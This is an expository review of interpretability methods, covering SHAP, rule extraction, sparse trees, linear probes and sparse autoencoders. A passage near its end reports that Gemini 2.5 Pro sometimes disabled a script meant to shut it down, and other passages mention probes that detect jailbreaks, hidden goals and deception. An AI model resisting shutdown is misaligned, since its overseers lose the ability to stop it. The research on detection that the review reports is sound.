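Although the table lists Shapley values as hard for tree ensembles, data scientists routinely compute them, as SHAP scores, for hundreds of trees. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) shows that they are hard to compute for the final yes-or-no decision but much easier for the score that an ensemble adds up before a cutoff turns it into a decision. The Shapley values of a sum are the sums of the Shapley values of its parts, so a program can handle one tree at a time.

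TreeSHAP, the method that Lundberg and colleagues introduced, does this. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives its running time as proportional to

number of trees × leaves per tree × depth²

which is 500 × 64 × 36, or about 1.2 million, for the bank's ensemble. Going through every subset of 50 features would mean about 10¹⁵ subsets.

The result is one number per feature. In an example from Lundberg and colleagues, a mortality score of 4 is the sum of 2.5, 0.5, 3 and −2 for four named features. *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) objects that these numbers alone are a black-box explanation of a black-box prediction, because someone who sees only them doesn't know why they have these values or why adding them makes sense.

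The numbers also leave out the rule that produced them. Suppose half of all applicants have delinquent lines, half have a high debt ratio, and the two problems are unrelated. Two invented models assign these risk points:

| Applicant's problems | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 8 | 8 |
| One of the two | 0 | 2 |
| Neither | 0 | −4 |

The average score is 2 in both models. For an applicant with both problems, SHAP also gives the same explanation in both models: 2 points to start with, 3 for the delinquent lines and 3 for the debt ratio. But the applicant needs different advice for each model. In model A, fixing either problem removes all 8 points, and fixing the other has no further effect. In model B, each fix removes 6 points.

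In model A, the score for one feature depends on the other feature's value. An applicant with the same delinquent lines but a low debt ratio gets 1 point for the lines instead of 3. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) proves that SHAP scores have this kind of dependence when a tree has learned an interaction between two features.

Lundberg and colleagues acknowledge that a single number per feature mixes the feature's own effect with its interactions, and they offer a more detailed version that scores pairs of features separately. For model A, it gives 2 points to each feature and 2 to the pair. For model B, it gives 3 to each feature and nothing to the pair, so a reader can tell the models apart. But with 50 features, a reader has 1,225 pairs to look at for every applicant, and a tree six questions deep can combine six features at once.

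When features are correlated, the scores also depend on the version of SHAP. Suppose that 80% of applicants with either problem also have the other. Model A can start with the question about delinquent lines or the one about debt, and both trees give every applicant the same score. According to *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, the most widely used version of SHAP can explain equivalent trees differently. For an applicant with both problems, this version gives 3.6 points to the lines and 1.2 to the debt if the delinquency question comes first, and the numbers swap if the debt question does. Another common version, which fills in missing features from a reference group, gives 2.4 points to each.

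SHAP scores still have uses. Lundberg and colleagues used them to monitor a hospital's model and find which features were making it less accurate over time. In 12 scenarios based on simple models, the scores also matched how people thought credit should be divided. This supports SHAP as a way to divide credit, but the participants did not have to find a mistake in a real ensemble.

### Replacing 32,000 rules with ten

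An ensemble can also supply the rules for a much smaller model. Liu and colleagues treat every path in an ensemble as a candidate rule and search for a short list of rules that together predict almost as well as the ensemble. Their program can shorten a long rule to its first one or two conditions, and it gives each selected rule a new weight. The user decides how many rules to keep.

The main example is predicting household income from 4,000 people's answers to a US survey. The table gives R², the share of the variation in income that a model accounts for, measured on new data.

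| Model | Number of rules | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Single tree | 4 | 0.28 |
| Extracted rules | 10 | 0.50 |
| 500 boosted trees | 32,000 | 0.55 |

The single tree scores 0.28, the ten rules 0.50 and the ensemble 0.55, so the ten rules close about 81% of the gap between the tree and the ensemble. The reported loss from choosing an interpretable model would be 0.27 if the baseline were the single tree, but 0.05 if it were the ten rules.

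The comparison is a little unfair to the single tree, because it has only four leaves and a larger one might have scored higher. Liu and colleagues also ran a fairer test on 25 datasets, in which their extracted rules consistently did better than other equally small tree-based models, including single trees trained to imitate the ensemble. Sets of ten rules lost a median of about 10% of the full ensemble's R².

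They also predicted how long patients stay in intensive care, using 21,023 admissions and 217 features. A single tree had an R² of 0.21, an ensemble of 1,000 trees had 0.32, and ten extracted rules had 0.31. They present the rules as a scorecard that adds days to the average stay or subtracts them. For example, it adds 2.93 days for a patient who was on a ventilator in the first 24 hours, with at least nine diagnosis codes and at least ten measurements of breath volume. It adds another 2.35 days if the patient was on a ventilator, did not come through the cardiac surgery unit and did not receive non-invasive ventilation. If no other rule applies, the prediction is 5.28 days above the average.

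The scorecard contains 19 conditions in total, so a doctor could work through it in a few minutes and question parts of it, such as whether the hospital really knows all the diagnosis codes on the first day. But nobody can read the effect of ventilation or of the diagnoses from a single line, because four of the ten rules depend on whether the patient was on a ventilator, three more use measurements taken from the ventilator, and four involve the number of diagnosis codes. Liu and colleagues allowed at most 25 rules in their main test against other ways of shrinking ensembles, so that people could examine the rules by hand, but they chose this limit themselves and did not test it on readers.

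The hospital would also have to use the ten rules to make its predictions. If it kept the ensemble, the scorecard would only be a post-hoc explanation.

### Optimal sparse trees

Single trees can also predict better than Breiman's grade of B suggests. He gave that grade to trees built by CART, a method he and three colleagues published in 1984. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that Breiman confused CART trees with decision trees in general. A more accurate tree may exist even if CART can't find it.

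CART is greedy, meaning that at each step it picks the question that helps most immediately, without considering later questions. This fails on the earlier example of a lamp that is on only when exactly one of two switches is up. A tree that checks both switches predicts the lamp perfectly, but neither switch helps on its own, so CART may start with an irrelevant feature instead.

Newer methods compare whole trees. GOSDT, one of the best known, looks for the tree with the lowest value of

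share of cases misclassified + λ × number of leaves

The user chooses λ, the penalty for each leaf. If λ is 0.01, an extra leaf is worth adding only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. There are far too many possible trees to try them all, so the program calculates the best result that a partly built tree could still achieve, and abandons that tree if it has already found another with a better result.

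Rudin writes that computers can now find accurate, sparse trees within seconds or minutes, even for large datasets, but some problems may take longer. *Learning Sparse Decision Trees via Transformer Variational Auto-Encoders* (2026) gives tree-search methods up to an hour, limits the trees to five levels and first converts continuous features into a fixed set of categories. The bank's tree might then be able to split the debt ratio at 30% or 40% but not at 37%. Jo and colleagues, whose trees also had to meet fairness limits, ran out of time after three hours. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) adds that these trees are optimal only for the training data, so they may not give the best predictions for new applicants.

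A dataset also usually has many trees that are almost equally good. Breiman found that removing 2–3% of the training data could produce a quite different tree with nearly the same error rate. This makes it risky to conclude that a feature is unimportant just because one tree leaves it out. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) describes a program that lists the good trees for a dataset, starting with the best. The bank's staff could choose a tree from this list, rejecting any in which more delinquent lines lead to a lower predicted risk.

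A sparse tree probably loses more accuracy on some problems than on others. Rudin expects little or no loss on most tabular data with noisy outcomes, where even the best model is often wrong, but does not expect this for images or language. Two of Breiman's results fit this pattern. The forest was barely more accurate than the single tree at predicting diabetes, which is hard to predict, but made almost three-quarters fewer errors at recognizing letters, where each case has a definite answer.

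An optimal sparse tree is the strongest candidate in this family for a model that people can check. A tree with five levels has at most 32 leaves and needs at most five comparisons per applicant, with nothing to add up. People in Slack's experiment also followed small trees more reliably than the other models. A scorecard of ten rules takes more work to check but may predict better. Liu and colleagues did not compare their rules with optimal trees, so researchers who want a strong interpretable baseline should try both.

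## Linear probes on neural networks

People can check a small decision tree partly because each of its questions is about a fact they can look up. A linear probe's formula is equally simple, but its inputs are a neural network's activations, which have no names.

### How researchers train and use a probe

As in the example of the bank's loan network, researchers train a probe by fitting a logistic regression to the activations that a finished network produces for labeled examples:

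z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

Here a₁, a₂ and so on are the activations at one layer. Training finds the weights w₁, w₂ and so on and the constant b, and z is in log-odds, as in the bank's formula. Suppose the network is a language model, the label is whether a user's request is harmful, and the layer has only three activations, which are 2.3, −0.5 and 1.1 for a certain request. If the weights are 0.8, 1.2 and −0.4 and the constant is 0.2, then z is 1.84 − 0.6 − 0.44 + 0.2 = 1, and the probe estimates a 73% chance that the request is harmful. A real language model has thousands of activations per layer, but the calculation is the same.

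A language model produces a set of activations for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Researchers often use only the last token's activations, because the model has processed the whole text by then. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) describes a probe with no weights to fit, which compares a text's activations with the average for the positive examples and the average for the negative ones.

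Papers use probes for three purposes. The oldest is to show that a network's activations contain certain information, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb.

Probes can also monitor a model with little computation while people use it. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained one on 4,046 examples to detect harmful requests to the language model Gemma 2. They tested it on 3,850 examples from other sources, including requests disguised by jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) that were not in the training data. The probe's AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen harmful request above a randomly chosen harmless one, was 0.999, while guessing would score 0.5. *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* describes probes as reasonable for detecting jailbreaks but much harder to evaluate for internal deception, because nobody can tell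 from the model's output alone whether it is being deceptive.

Researchers also use linear probes as a simple baseline for newer interpretability methods, especially sparse autoencoders (SAEs). If a method meant to reveal a network's concepts can't detect a concept as well as logistic regression can, researchers may doubt that the method is worth the effort.

### Why nobody can read a probe's weights

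A probe on thousands of activations fails most of the transparency tests described earlier. A person can't do the sum by hand in reasonable time, and they can't interpret a weight of 0.8 on activation 17 unless they know what activation 17 stands for. A large weight may also belong to a suppressor, an activation that only cancels out noise in other activations.

People can still learn about a probe from the texts it scores highly. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to distinguish ChatGPT's writing from human writing, then ran it on 2.8 million tokens of other text. The highest scores were on punctuation. In the training data, ChatGPT's texts more often ended with a period and the human texts with a space, so the probe had picked up a quirk of the dataset. This method is useful for finding faults, but it relies on the probe's outputs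 and would work just as well on a classifier that isn't considered simple.

### Control tasks

A probe's high accuracy can also be misleading, because the probe might have learned to do the task with little help from the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on the activations of ELMo, a language model released in 2018, to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as singular noun, each word had.

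They then made a control task by giving every distinct word a random tag and keeping that tag wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might always count as an adverb, for example. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two accuracies the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on real tags − accuracy on random tags

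They compared linear probes with small neural networks trained on the same activations.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger network was barely better at the real task but far better at memorizing random tags, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. This is a good argument for simple probes, but it doesn't bear on whether a person can read them. Even the linear probe got 71.2% of the random tags right, so a linear model with enough inputs can memorize a lot.

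The choice of measure also changed which of ELMo's layers scored higher. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make it easier to identify each word.

Other researchers soon questioned the test. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task doesn't resemble language. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible model for the task is a pure memorizer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity gave the wrong ranking. Its method got 74.48% of the random tags right, which made it look like the least selective probe, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. The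 test depends on the assumption that only the probe can learn random tags, which may not hold when a probing method uses the language model's own ability to learn.

Researchers still use control tasks, but now design them to rule out a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will work when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The paper's control shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one language model and 0.263 for the other.

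### Information that the network doesn't use

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode a property. The network may still not use that property when it produces its output. To find out, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) studied a neural network for particle physics. The data come from IceCube, a detector buried in the Antarctic ice that records flashes of light from passing particles. The network condenses each event into 256 activations, and a final component, the head, uses them to estimate the direction the particle came from. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on these activations and found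 a feature that was active for bright events with little noise.

Removing this feature raised the error in the estimated direction by 0.03 degrees, about as much as removing unrelated features did. Replacing all 256 activations with their averages shifted the estimate by 56 degrees, so the head depended heavily on the activations but hardly at all on this feature. Probes for known physical quantities led to a similar conclusion, because the combinations of activations the probes identified had little in common with the combination that affected the head most.

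The researchers then trained a second head on the same activations to predict the size of the direction error. Removing the bright-event feature now raised the predicted error by roughly a third, which makes sense because bright, clean events are easier to reconstruct. The result also means that some parts of the network may use this information while others don't.

Causal tests can mislead too. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes an experiment in which an edit to the activations changed a model's answer through a route that had been inactive before the edit. The result therefore did not show how the model normally reaches its answer. Conversely, removing a route that a network uses may change nothing if a second route leads to the same answer.

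### Ordinary probes against SAE probes

Probes can also take an SAE's features as input instead of the raw activations. Researchers hoped these probes would be more reliable because they would depend on a few meaningful concepts and be less likely to fit noise.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline made the front page. For each task, they took the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average values differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression on them. The competing methods, which included logistic regression, boosted trees and a small neural network, used the raw activations.

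An SAE probe could beat an ordinary one on some tasks by luck, especially if researchers tried many versions and reported the best. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore tested whether someone who already had the ordinary methods would gain anything from adding SAE probes. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and scored it on separate test data. With plenty of balanced training data, they ended up choosing an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance. SAE probes also brought no overall gain when training data were scarce, unbalanced or partly mislabeled, or when the test data differed from the training data.

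An earlier study by Anthropic had found a small advantage for SAE probes. It had taken each feature's highest value across all the tokens in a text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had read only the last token. When they gave their SAE probes the same access to the whole text, the probes did much better. But the ordinary probes were still reading only the last token, so the researchers built a stronger one that could also read every token. It learns two sets of weights, q and v:

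score = sum over tokens of (share of attention × token score)

Each token's score is a sum of its activations, weighted by v. Its share of attention comes from a similar sum weighted by q, converted so that the shares add up to 1 across the text. The text's score is the sum of the token scores, each multiplied by its share. For example, if three tokens have scores of 3, 0 and −1 and shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the text's score is 2.1 + 0 − 0.1 = 2.

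| SAE probes | Ordinary probes | How often the SAE probes won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Highest value across tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Better of the two | Better of last token and attention | 8.7% |

More than half of the apparent gain from SAEs disappeared once the baseline could also read the whole text. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that the researchers were repeatedly misled by promising SAE results that vanished when they looked hard for a better baseline. The stronger baseline is harder to understand than the one it replaced, because it has twice as many unnamed weights and each token's influence depends on the rest of the text.

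Lamsiyah and colleagues caution against explaining every disagreement this way. Another study reported an advantage for SAE classifiers over last-token probes, but it also used different data and methods, so nobody knows how much a better baseline would reduce that advantage.

Smith and colleagues found that SAE probes did worse than ordinary probes on unfamiliar jailbreaks, the opposite of what they had expected. A probe on a single SAE feature didn't fit the training data well. A probe on about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse than the ordinary probe on new ones. Part of the reason is that the SAE's reconstruction loses some relevant information. When the researchers trained an ordinary probe on the reconstructed activations, its AUROC on the new requests fell by 0.04 to 0.05.

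Probes also outperform sparse autoencoders (SAEs) when the labels are certain, so messy labels don't fully explain the gap. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations built from known features. Ordinary probes had an average F1 of 0.974, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. But the probes were trained on the correct labels and the SAE was not. Researchers don't have that advantage when they don't yet know which features to look for.

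An ordinary probe and single SAE features performed very differently in the neutrino study. The probe separated the events with the largest direction errors from those with the smallest with an AUROC of 0.925, compared with 0.787 for a classifier based on five standard measurements, such as the total amount of light. No single SAE feature passed the researchers' tests for this task. To pass, a feature had to separate the two groups on new data and also among events matched on brightness and other properties, so that it couldn't succeed just by tracking those properties.

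The comparison is uneven because the probe could combine all 256 activations, while each SAE feature was tested alone. But combining SAE features makes the result harder to interpret. To predict how closely an event's light followed a straight line, the researchers needed 128 features to get 90% of the performance of all 1,024. A physicist could perhaps study one named feature, but a weighted sum of 128 is not much easier to interpret than the probe.

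### Accuracy, checking and discovery

The ordinary probe's wins are good evidence for using it as a detector. They don't make it the easier method to check. An SAE probe with 16 features gives its reader 16 inputs that may have meaningful names, though the names can be wrong. In Kantamneni's study, a feature that was excellent at detecting places in Italy had the automatic label "names of researchers and scientific authors". (Whether SAE features have clear meanings at all is a separate question.)

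The same study shows how such inputs can help. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". An SAE feature for mentions of living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on their French translations. The researchers tried the phrase in 15 other languages and found that the feature responded most strongly to English and not at all to French. The SAE probe lost the accuracy comparison on this task, but the researchers could trace its failure to this feature.

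*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) argues that the SAE's poor results all come from tasks where the researcher already knows which concept to look for. A probe suits those tasks because someone can label examples of the concept. Suppose instead that a newspaper wants to know what makes readers click on headlines. It can train a probe to predict clicks, but the probe's weights won't reveal that headlines about, say, protests do well. An SAE provides a list of candidate concepts, and the newspaper can check which ones go with more clicks. The paper concludes that researchers shouldn't stop using SAEs to discover unknown concepts just because probes do better on known ones.

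This distinction is sensible, although probes can sometimes help with discovery too. An SAE feature for question marks led Smith and colleagues to notice that only the harmless requests in their data contained questions. They fixed the problem before training the ordinary probe, so the SAE contributed to the probe's near-perfect score. They doubt they would have noticed the problem with probes alone, without reading through the data, but they add that Kantamneni's method of looking at a probe's highest-scoring texts might have worked.

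Kantamneni and colleagues had a similar experience with a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A single SAE feature for bad grammar did not match many of the labels, and a panel of three language models judged about 25% of the labels to be wrong. An ordinary probe flagged many of the same sentences, but the researchers checked this only after the SAE feature had revealed the problem. On the mislabeled sentences, the feature was right considerably more often than the probe, probably because the SAE had never trained on the faulty labels.

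### Should interpretability methods have to beat cheap baselines?

Partly because of results like these, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reduced its work on SAEs. In December 2025, the team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which recommends choosing a concrete task that would show real progress toward safer AI and trying the simplest methods on it first, such as prompting, probing or reading the model's written reasoning. The essay recommends developing more complicated methods only when those fail.

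In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), the blogger yogesh objected that this puts interpretability research at an unfair disadvantage, because looking inside a model takes extra work and the results have to compete with black-box methods that don't require it. The essay describes two scoreboards, one for how much researchers have learned about a model and one for how much they have improved some measure of its behavior. In practice, yogesh fears, only the second will count, and the research that survives will be whatever improved the measure, even if it taught nobody anything.

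The Google DeepMind essay already contains much of the reply. Its team spent much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs reconstruct activations, and says it learned little about whether SAEs were useful until it tried them on practical tasks. If a probe does the same job with less effort, SAEs need some other justification. The essay also accepts that a task can measure understanding. In one experiment it cites, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and others who didn't know the goal tried to discover it.

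Simple methods that don't examine a model's activations can also lead to understanding. The team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was supposed to shut it down. They read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish its math problems and to allow the shutdown. They tested this explanation by stating in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, and the model then always complied.

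Overhead is a weaker objection to SAEs when the baseline is a probe than when it is a black-box method, because a probe also needs access to the activations. An SAE also requires researchers to train and label a dictionary. This extra work may be worthwhile if they reuse the dictionary for many questions, especially questions for which they have no labeled examples.

But yogesh is right that a score on a detection task can't substitute for understanding. A paper that offers SAE features as a better detector should show that they outperform a well-built probe. A paper that claims the features help people understand a model should test people. For instance, it could give some people the features and others only simpler tools, then compare how often each group finds a hidden goal or a planted fault. Neither Kantamneni's 113 tasks nor the jailbreak tests measured anything like this.

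## Sparse features compared with neurons and random directions

Linear probes are easy to train but hard to interpret. SAE features are considered more interpretable, but that reputation comes from a comparison with single neurons, which are very hard to interpret. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic reported that SAE features made sense to a human rater far more often than single neurons did. This result supports calling SAEs interpretable only if single neurons are a fair baseline and the tests are sound. A high score means little if an SAE with random components can get one too. Studies from 2026 found problems with both the baseline and the tests.

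### Why researchers expected sparsity to help

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) studied a small language model with 512 neurons. One neuron was active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Its activity alone doesn't show which of the four kinds of text is present.

One possible cause is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. The combinations overlap, but this causes little interference if the concepts are sparse, meaning that only a few occur in any one text. A passage about tax law, for example, rarely also contains Korean and DNA sequences. Sparsity should also help researchers separate the concepts. There are infinitely many ways to write 512 activations as a sum of 4,096 directions,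 but far fewer if the sum can use only a few directions.

Sparsity alone doesn't give a neuron a single meaning. Bricken and colleagues tried training language models in which very few neurons were active at a time, and single neurons still responded to unrelated things. They explain this with a toy model that uses one on-off neuron to predict which of four equally common tokens, A, B, C or D, comes next. If the neuron is on only for A, the model gets A right but has to guess among the other three, and its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favors the neuron with two meanings. Training an SAE doesn't necessarily favor such neurons, because an SAE learns to copy activations rather than predict tokens.

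### How an SAE learns its features

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns a network's activations, x, into a much longer list of feature activations, z₁, z₂ and so on, most of which are zero. The decoder stores one direction, d, for each feature, and uses them to rebuild the original:

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + constant

Training minimizes the sum of a reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty:

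loss = (squared distance between x and x̂) + λ × (|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The researcher chooses λ. A higher value produces fewer active features and a worse copy.

Suppose a layer has only two neurons, with activations of 1.2 and 1.6, and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE could rebuild the activations exactly as 1.2 times the first direction plus 1.6 times the second, with a penalty of 2.8λ, or as 2 times the third direction, with a penalty of 2λ. Having the third direction in the dictionary therefore lowers the total penalty if many texts produce activations along it.

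Nothing in the loss measures whether such a direction stands for one concept, so researchers have to test for that afterwards.

Newer versions enforce sparsity in other ways. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of features for each input and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some inputs can use more features than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold that a feature must exceed to count as active.

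### How a feature gets its label

A dictionary can contain tens of thousands of features, too many for people to label by hand, so researchers usually use a language model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a typical procedure. For each feature, they collected up to 15 texts that activated it most strongly and asked GPT-4o-mini for a short description, such as "math expressions". They then gave a separate copy of GPT-4o-mini the description, 50 new texts that activated the feature to varying degrees, and 50 random texts that didn't activate it. The feature's score is the share of these 100 texts that the second copy sorted correctly, so guessing would score about 0.5.

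An older version of the test requires more detailed predictions. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted it to images by captioning every patch of a picture. A language model reads the captions and the feature's label, then predicts how active the feature is on each patch, from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

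Both versions give high scores to labels that predict when a feature is active, but the version with random texts is lenient. If a feature responds only to boiling, the label "cooking" would still score well because few random texts are about cooking, but someone who relied on it would wrongly expect the feature to respond to a salad recipe. The score also doesn't measure what the feature does to the network's output. Bricken and colleagues list as a separate requirement that a useful feature's effects should be understandable and fit the texts that activate it.

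### The comparison that made SAEs "interpretable"

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion sets of activations from their 512-neuron model, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. They focused on one with 4,096. A human rater scored a sample of features and neurons without knowing which were which. The rubric went up to 14. Cammarata's October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, reports that the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The SAE features scored much higher. They also did better when one language model wrote the descriptions and another predicted activations from them.

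The blinding makes this good evidence that the features were easier to understand than the neurons in that model. But the model had a single layer, and its 512 neurons had to represent everything from Hebrew to legal language, so they were an easy baseline to beat. The rating also covered features one at a time and didn't test whether anyone could use them to follow or correct a prediction.

### Testing SAEs on planted features

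Nobody knows the true concepts inside a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial data. They generated 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each set of activations by adding up about 20 of them. They gave the SAEs dictionaries of exactly 3,200 entries and a target of exactly 20 active features, an advantage that a researcher with a real network would lack.

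To check whether an SAE had found a planted feature, the researchers looked for the most similar direction in its dictionary. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles.

When all the planted features were equally common, three of the four kinds of SAE explained about 67% of the variation in the activations but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a match with similarity above 0.8. The fourth kind, TopK, recovered 99.9%. The researchers then made some features up to about 20,000 times as common as others, which is closer to real text. All four now explained about 71% of the variation, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other three 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

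An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well with the wrong features. TopK's success in the easier setting shows that this failure isn't inevitable. Korznikov and colleagues argue that real networks would be harder still, because the concepts in them are correlated. But real networks may be easier in one respect, since the artificial data had 20 active features in 100 dimensions, while the SAEs in the main tests on a real network used about 160 features in 2,304 dimensions.

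### SAEs with random parts

For those tests, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 features on activations from a middle layer of the language model Gemma 2 2B. They also trained three baselines, in which some parts start out random and training can't change them, or can change them only a little:

- In the *frozen decoder*, every feature keeps a random direction. Training adjusts only the encoder, which determines when each feature is active.
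- In the *frozen encoder*, the encoder's weights stay random. Training adjusts the directions and the threshold above which each feature counts as active.
- In the *soft-frozen decoder*, the encoder trains freely and the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

If the usual tests detect meaningful features, an ordinary SAE should beat all three by a wide margin. One test measures how well a classifier can recognize a concept, such as the sentiment of a review, from the single most relevant feature. Another measures whether editing features can change one fact while leaving a related one intact. The researchers take a statement that Paris is in France, replace some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", and let the model continue the text. The edit succeeds if the model now places Paris in Japan but still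 gives French as the language spoken there.

| Test (BatchTopK) | Ordinary SAE | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Classifying with one feature | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Editing facts | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

On automatic labels, the baselines reached 0.87 and the ordinary SAE 0.90. The paper's headline comparisons use the best baseline for each test, which gives 0.69 against 0.72 for classification and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. No single baseline achieved all of these scores.

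A label score of 0.87 is not evidence that an SAE found a network's own concepts if an SAE with nearly random directions scores the same. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the size of the dictionary inflates the classification scores, because with tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by chance.

The result is much weaker evidence about whether the features of an ordinary SAE are real. The baseline that did best on labels had a fully trained encoder, and the encoder determines which texts activate a feature, which is what a label describes. The baseline with a frozen encoder is the stricter check because chance determines which texts activate its features, and only about 30% of those features had label scores above 0.7.

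The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any of its directions could reach a given concept's direction, to within the allowed distance, is below 10⁻³¹⁵. But a direction can be useful without matching the concept exactly. One that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a direction at right angles to that starting point, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Training can therefore adjust these features considerably. When the researchers raised the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which reduces the 0.6 to about 0.3, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and the classification score from 0.66 to 0.64. The scores fell only slightly under a much tighter limit, so the tests are still too easy.

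Ordinary SAEs also usually outperformed the baselines. Across three layers from two language models, they were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for classification and 20 of 30 for editing. There were only three training runs per model, so some of the other differences may also be real. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a critique of current evaluation, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

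A related check applies an ordinary SAE to a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares interpretability research to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard statistical analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it ran many tests without correcting for their number. Similarly, SAEs and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks that have never been trained. One possible reason is that even a random network gives the same word similar activations each time, so a feature labelled "the word Monday" may reflect the structure of the text rather than anything the network has learned.

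### How reliable the benchmarks are

A gap of 0.03 between an SAE and a random baseline could also be noise. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the tests from SAEBench, the standard collection, five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. Chanin used the spread of the scores to calculate how large a difference between two single runs must be before it is unlikely to be chance.

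| Test | Smallest reliable difference | Gap in Korznikov's headline results |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic labels | 0.016 | 0.03 for the ordinary SAE |
| Classifying with one feature | 0.035 | 0.03 for the ordinary SAE |
| Editing facts | 0.004 | 0.01 for the baseline |

By this standard, the ordinary SAE's lead on labels is probably real, and its lead on classification may not be. The baseline's lead on editing looks reliable too, but Chanin's thresholds account only for randomness in the test, and retraining the same SAE adds more variation. In Korznikov's experiments, the ordinary SAE's editing score had a standard deviation of about 0.05 across three training runs, so a lead of 0.01 is too small to be evidence of a real difference.

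Two other SAEBench tests have worse problems. Both remove a few features and measure the effect on separate classifiers. One checks whether this stops a classifier from relying on a false association, such as that all doctors are male. The other checks whether it damages the classifier for one profession without damaging those for others. In some standard settings, scores on these tests fell as the SAE trained, so an untrained SAE would have looked better than a trained one. Chanin recommends against using either test to judge SAEs.

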